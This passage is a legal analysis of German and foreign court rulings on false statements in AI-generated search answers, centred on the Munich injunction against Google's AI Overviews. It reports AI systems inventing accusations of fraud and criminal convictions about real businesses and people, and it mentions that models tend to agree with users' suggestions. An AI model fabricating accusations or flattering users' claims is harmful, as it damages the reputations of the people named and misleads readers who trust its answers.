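One of the publishers owns 12 imprints and sells their titles through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On January 20, 2026, a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", produced an AI Overview. It began, in PPC Land's translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". The overview linked the shop to two other companies, accused the shop of luring customers into subscription traps and changing names to avoid being identified, and advised readers on how to resist the shop's demands.

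A second search six days later produced a differently worded overview with similar accusations. This overview also included a claim that people had received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another company and mentioned neither publisher. A searcher could find the accusations without already suspecting the shop, because Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") when someone typed the shop's name. Google's search box had similarly suggested "lawsuit" for Wolf River Electric.

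### The notices in February 2026

On February 2 the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google and demanded that it promise to stop, with a penalty if it broke the promise. They also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, where they resubmitted the complaint. On February 10 a search still produced a similar overview. Google asked for more information on February 24.

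By the hearing on April 23, the overviews had changed, and some now included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google argued that this showed it had done enough, but it never gave the promise the publishers had asked for.

### Why the court treated the overviews as Google's own content

German law lets people and companies demand that someone stop violating their rights, even if that party is not at fault. Courts distinguish between a direct interferer, who causes the violation, and an indirect interferer, who contributes to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews.

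The court first looked at the form of the text. A list of search results contains links and short excerpts from other people's pages, whereas the overviews answered the question with "yes", sorted the accusations under new headings and added advice. None of this came from the linked pages in that form. Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms, so the court held Google responsible for the result.

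The more important reason was that the overviews contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. No page connected the publishers with the two other companies or accused them of frequently changing names. This is the strongest part of the reasoning, because a company can hardly claim to be repeating someone else's statement if nobody else made it.

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court had ruled that search engines do not have to check pages before linking to them, partly because they have no contact with the authors and partly because the internet would be unusable without search. The Munich court found that neither reason applied, because Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can still find pages through ordinary links if there is no overview.

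The other decision, from 2013, concerned autocomplete and made Google responsible for a suggestion only once Google knew that it might violate someone's rights. The Munich court distinguished between suggesting a question and answering it. Seeing "scam" suggested next to a company's name may make a reader suspect the company, but the overview stated that the suspicion was correct.

The court also considered what would happen if Google won. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over accusations they had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for an invented accusation that took some checking to disprove.

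### Why links to the sources did not protect Google

Google argued that sensible users know they should not blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court accepted that users might be able to check the links, but held that the possibility of disproving a statement does not free its author from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. Readers can also understand an overview without opening any links, and the two in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

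A more prominent warning might weaken part of this argument, but it would not affect the finding that Google had created a new statement. In Walters v. OpenAI, by contrast, the warnings helped OpenAI because the court asked whether the particular reader could reasonably have believed the answer.

### Why the liability privileges did not apply

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that store other people's content from liability until they learn that it is illegal. The Munich court refused Google this protection because Google had done more than store content. It also refused to apply the German rule under which a search engine has to act only after notice of an obvious violation.

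Google might have faced an injunction even if it had won on this point. The court noted that the Digital Services Act allows national courts to order even a protected company to stop a violation.

The judgment is less clear about what a company must do before anyone complains. The court suggested that Google might have to check an overview only after someone had pointed out a possible problem. It did not decide this, because the publishers had notified Google by email and through its form. It rejected the idea that only obvious violations count. It is therefore safer for a person in a similar position to complain first, even though the court classed Google as a direct interferer.

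### Opinions written by an algorithm

The court treated the claim that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or poorly argued. But this opinion rested mainly on the invented connection with the two other companies. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm, rather than a person at Google, had formed the opinion.

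Other accusations were claims of fact, such as that the shop did not unlock digital content customers had paid for. Because these could seriously damage a business, Google had to show that they were true. It submitted customer reviews and forum posts, some about subscriptions that customers had paid for but not received. The court found that anonymous reviews were not enough. This was an interim proceeding with limited evidence, so the court did not finally decide whether any individual customer's complaint was justified.

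### The terms of the injunction and the part that failed

The injunction prohibits eight statements about the parent company and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the AI Overviews. The prohibited statements include the accusations about scams, subscription traps and name changes. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, or lead to the detention of its managers for up to six months. The court refused to limit the ban to Germany.

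The publishers lost on two other statements. One was that they worked with a certain debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

The other statement was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court rejected this part because it found the statement in neither overview. But the first overview, as reproduced in LG München I, ends with a sentence that uses almost exactly those words, which the court appears to have overlooked. This had little practical effect, since the injunction covers the broader accusation of dubious business practices, but it shows why a complaint should quote each statement and mark where it appears.

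Each publisher has to pay 10 percent of the court fees, and Google has to pay the rest.

Google announced in June that it planned to appeal, saying the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). In July, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* listed the injunction as in force. No appeal decision appears to have been reported by early December 2026. This proceeding cannot lead to a ruling from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, because that court does not review interim injunctions.

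### How an injunction differs from damages

The injunction restricts what Google may do in the future. The publishers receive no money from it, and any fine Google has to pay goes to the state. To win damages in Germany for harm already done, the publishers would normally have to prove that Google acted intentionally or negligently and show what the overviews had cost them.

An injunction therefore suits someone who discovers a false accusation early or cannot tell which customers it drove away. It helps someone like Ashley MacIsaac, who had already lost a concert, much less. It also binds only the company named in the order, so the Munich injunction, which covers Google's AI Overviews, would not stop a competitor's chatbot from making the same accusation.

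### A ban on statements whose wording changes

Google cannot comply with an injunction against an AI Overview by deleting a sentence and not publishing it again, as a newspaper could, because its system writes a new text for each search. The Munich court accepted that the original overviews were no longer appearing, but found that Google could not rule out their return. In the court's view, only a promise backed by a penalty would have removed the risk of repetition.

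Google also argued that the ban was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The court found the reproduced overviews specific enough. German courts generally extend such a ban to statements that have essentially the same meaning, so replacing "scam" with "swindle" would probably not be enough to comply.

Google could comply in several ways. It could stop showing overviews for searches that contain the publishers' names, which would leave the ordinary links in place but also remove accurate summaries. It could filter out the prohibited accusations, which would keep more of the useful text but have the same weaknesses as other phrase filters. It could also have a second model compare each overview with its sources before displaying it, which would catch more invented connections, though the second model can make mistakes too.

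Even a good filter may not prevent every violation. If it lets a prohibited statement through in one of every 1,000 overviews, and people search for the publishers 5,000 times a year, the statement would appear about five times a year, with a more than 99 percent chance of appearing at least once. German courts fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault, so records of careful testing could help its defense if the filter missed a statement. A company that had only checked that the original search no longer produced the original text would have a weaker defense.

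### Aachen: a doctor and another man's conviction

In September 2026, the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich decision in a case about a private individual. Its order concerned AI Mode, a part of Google Search where an AI answers users' questions and follow-up questions. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes what happened to the applicant, a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June.

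On August 28 a colleague told him about a search for his name and the German word for being released from duty. The answer stated that his employer had released him, a criminal court had convicted him, and he had been involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this was about another former professor.

The doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the mix-up, but Google refused to act. A lawyer's letter on September 15 did not help either. On September 24 the court banned three versions of the text, less than four weeks after the doctor learned of them. By comparison, noyb's complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen was still pending after 20 months.

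The doctor supported his case with a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. Few applicants will have judges who already know the facts, so most should submit court records along with their own denial.

The court held that Google could easily have checked the answer, and that Google's own AI would have recognized the statements as false if Google had confronted it with the doctor's objections. This is a weak test because models often agree with what a user suggests, so the AI might also have accepted a false objection. Comparing the answer with the cited pages, as the Munich court proposed, is more reliable. But the order does not depend on the AI's ability to check itself, since Google had received a detailed explanation and still refused to act.

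### Rulings for Google in Berlin and Frankfurt

The Berlin Regional Court II reached a very different conclusion about AI Overviews and AI Mode on June 1, 2026. A perfume company wanted to stop Google from using its trademarks in answers that listed cheaper imitations of its products when users asked for them.

In LG Berlin II (2026), the court rejected the request. It found that a reasonably attentive user understands an AI answer as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content. The many links and previews supported this view. The court also found that Google does not control what the answers contain, because that depends on what others have published and how well it matches the question.

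The Berlin and Munich courts therefore disagree about what users understand and how much control Google has. Part of the difference is that the cases involved different law. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using the trademarks in its own advertising or other commercial communication, while the Munich court had to decide who was responsible for damaging statements. The perfume company also said that its case was not about Google failing to act after a complaint.

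The facts also differed, since the perfume answers summarized comparisons from other websites, whereas the Munich overviews invented a connection. The Berlin court's description of an AI summary fits a faithful summary much better than an invented one, because if an accusation is on no website, the content of the answer can't depend only on what other people have published.

The law firm SKW Schwarz sees a common principle in the two decisions: if users understand an answer as the company's own statement, the company loses much or all of the special protection that search engines and hosts enjoy. On that reading, the page's design matters as well as the text.

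In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled for Google because the AI Overview in dispute was not false. It accepted, however, that a powerful company could in principle be unlawfully obstructing a business by showing a false overview. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* notes that this would let companies use antitrust law against false AI texts. That could help a firm whose customers read a false summary and never open its website, though a private person probably could not use antitrust law this way.

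### Grok in Hamburg and an appeal from Hamm

On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, over a false statement that the German campaign group Campact received public funding. Grok had posted the statement on the social network X, so Campact could show that the public had access to it, which is much harder with an answer in a private chat.

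Vetrugno counts the Hamburg and Frankfurt decisions and a May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm as signs that German courts are converging on liability for AI output. The Hamm court based its ruling on unfair competition law. But Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin decision, and the Frankfurt plaintiff lost, so the courts agree less than Vetrugno suggests.

The Hamm case may become the most important of them because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry more weight than any of the regional decisions. That ruling might still not settle how to treat false statements about people, since unfair competition law protects consumers and competitors rather than a person's reputation.

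### Australia and Canada

ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, a whistleblower and then an Australian mayor, as a criminal. Hood threatened OpenAI with what could have been the first defamation lawsuit over the chatbot, and in March 2023 his lawyers wrote to the company, giving it 28 days to correct the error. The settlement shows that a formal letter can lead to a correction, but it left the claim without a ruling from an Australian court.

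In most of Australia, a plaintiff has to send the publisher a notice describing the accusation before suing for defamation, which gives the publisher a chance to offer a correction. The plaintiff also has to prove serious harm. A false answer seen only by the person it is about would hardly meet this requirement.

In 2022 Australia's High Court ruled that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it in its search results. Google's position might be weaker for an AI summary that adds a new accusation, for much the same reason as in Munich.

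An Australian error from 2025 would have raised this question. According to UTS (2026), the *Sydney Morning Herald* credited one of its artists by name for illustrating a story about an old child murder case, and Google's AI summary then named the artist as the alleged murderer. Martin Bernklau's case involved the same kind of role error. Google corrected the summary quickly, and UTS mentions no lawsuit.

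Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google in Canada, but a filed claim does not establish that Google is liable. Canadian defamation law does favor him, though. A plaintiff has to show that the words would damage his reputation, that they were about him and that someone else received them. The court then presumes that they were false and caused harm, and the defendant has to prove that they were true or rely on another defense.

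MacIsaac can also cite the concert he lost. The main dispute may therefore be whether Google published the overview or only passed on other people's information.

### Ireland and China

In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the news site BNN Breaking over an article about another broadcaster's trial. Microsoft's news portal, MSN, had shown the article with Fanning's photograph. The case is partly about automated news selection rather than a chatbot's answer, but the harm is similar because readers could have thought Fanning was the broadcaster on trial.

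In China, a user sued an AI company after its chatbot gave false information about a university and promised compensation if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the company, holding that the chatbot's promise did not bind it. The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which meant that the user had to prove fault, and found that the company had taken reasonable precautions.

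The case did not concern anyone's reputation, so a Chinese court might treat an invented conviction differently. But the ruling resembles one part of Walters, where the plaintiff lost because he could not show what OpenAI should have done better.

### How the legal tests compare

The table leaves out cases that ended without a decision on responsibility. The row for Canada describes ordinary defamation law, which courts there have not yet fully applied to AI summaries.

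| Court or country | Whose statement is it? | Is fault needed? | What does notice do? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich and Aachen | Google's | No | Strengthens the case; Munich left open whether it is required | Injunction, with fines for violations |
| Berlin (trademark case) | Other websites', summarized by Google | Not decided | The company did not rely on it | None |
| Hangzhou (accuracy case) | Output of the company's service | Yes | Not the main issue | None |
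| Canada | Unsettled for AI summaries | Generally not, though some defenses depend on care | Can defeat a defense that the company was an innocent distributor | Mainly damages |
| United States | Unsettled | Yes, and public figures must prove actual malice | Can be evidence of fault | Mainly damages |

Who has to prove the truth can matter as much as fault. In Munich, Google had to show that the more damaging factual claims were true, and in Canada a defendant normally has to do the same. An American plaintiff usually has to prove that the statement was false, which is difficult if the chatbot has invented a lawsuit without naming a court or a date.
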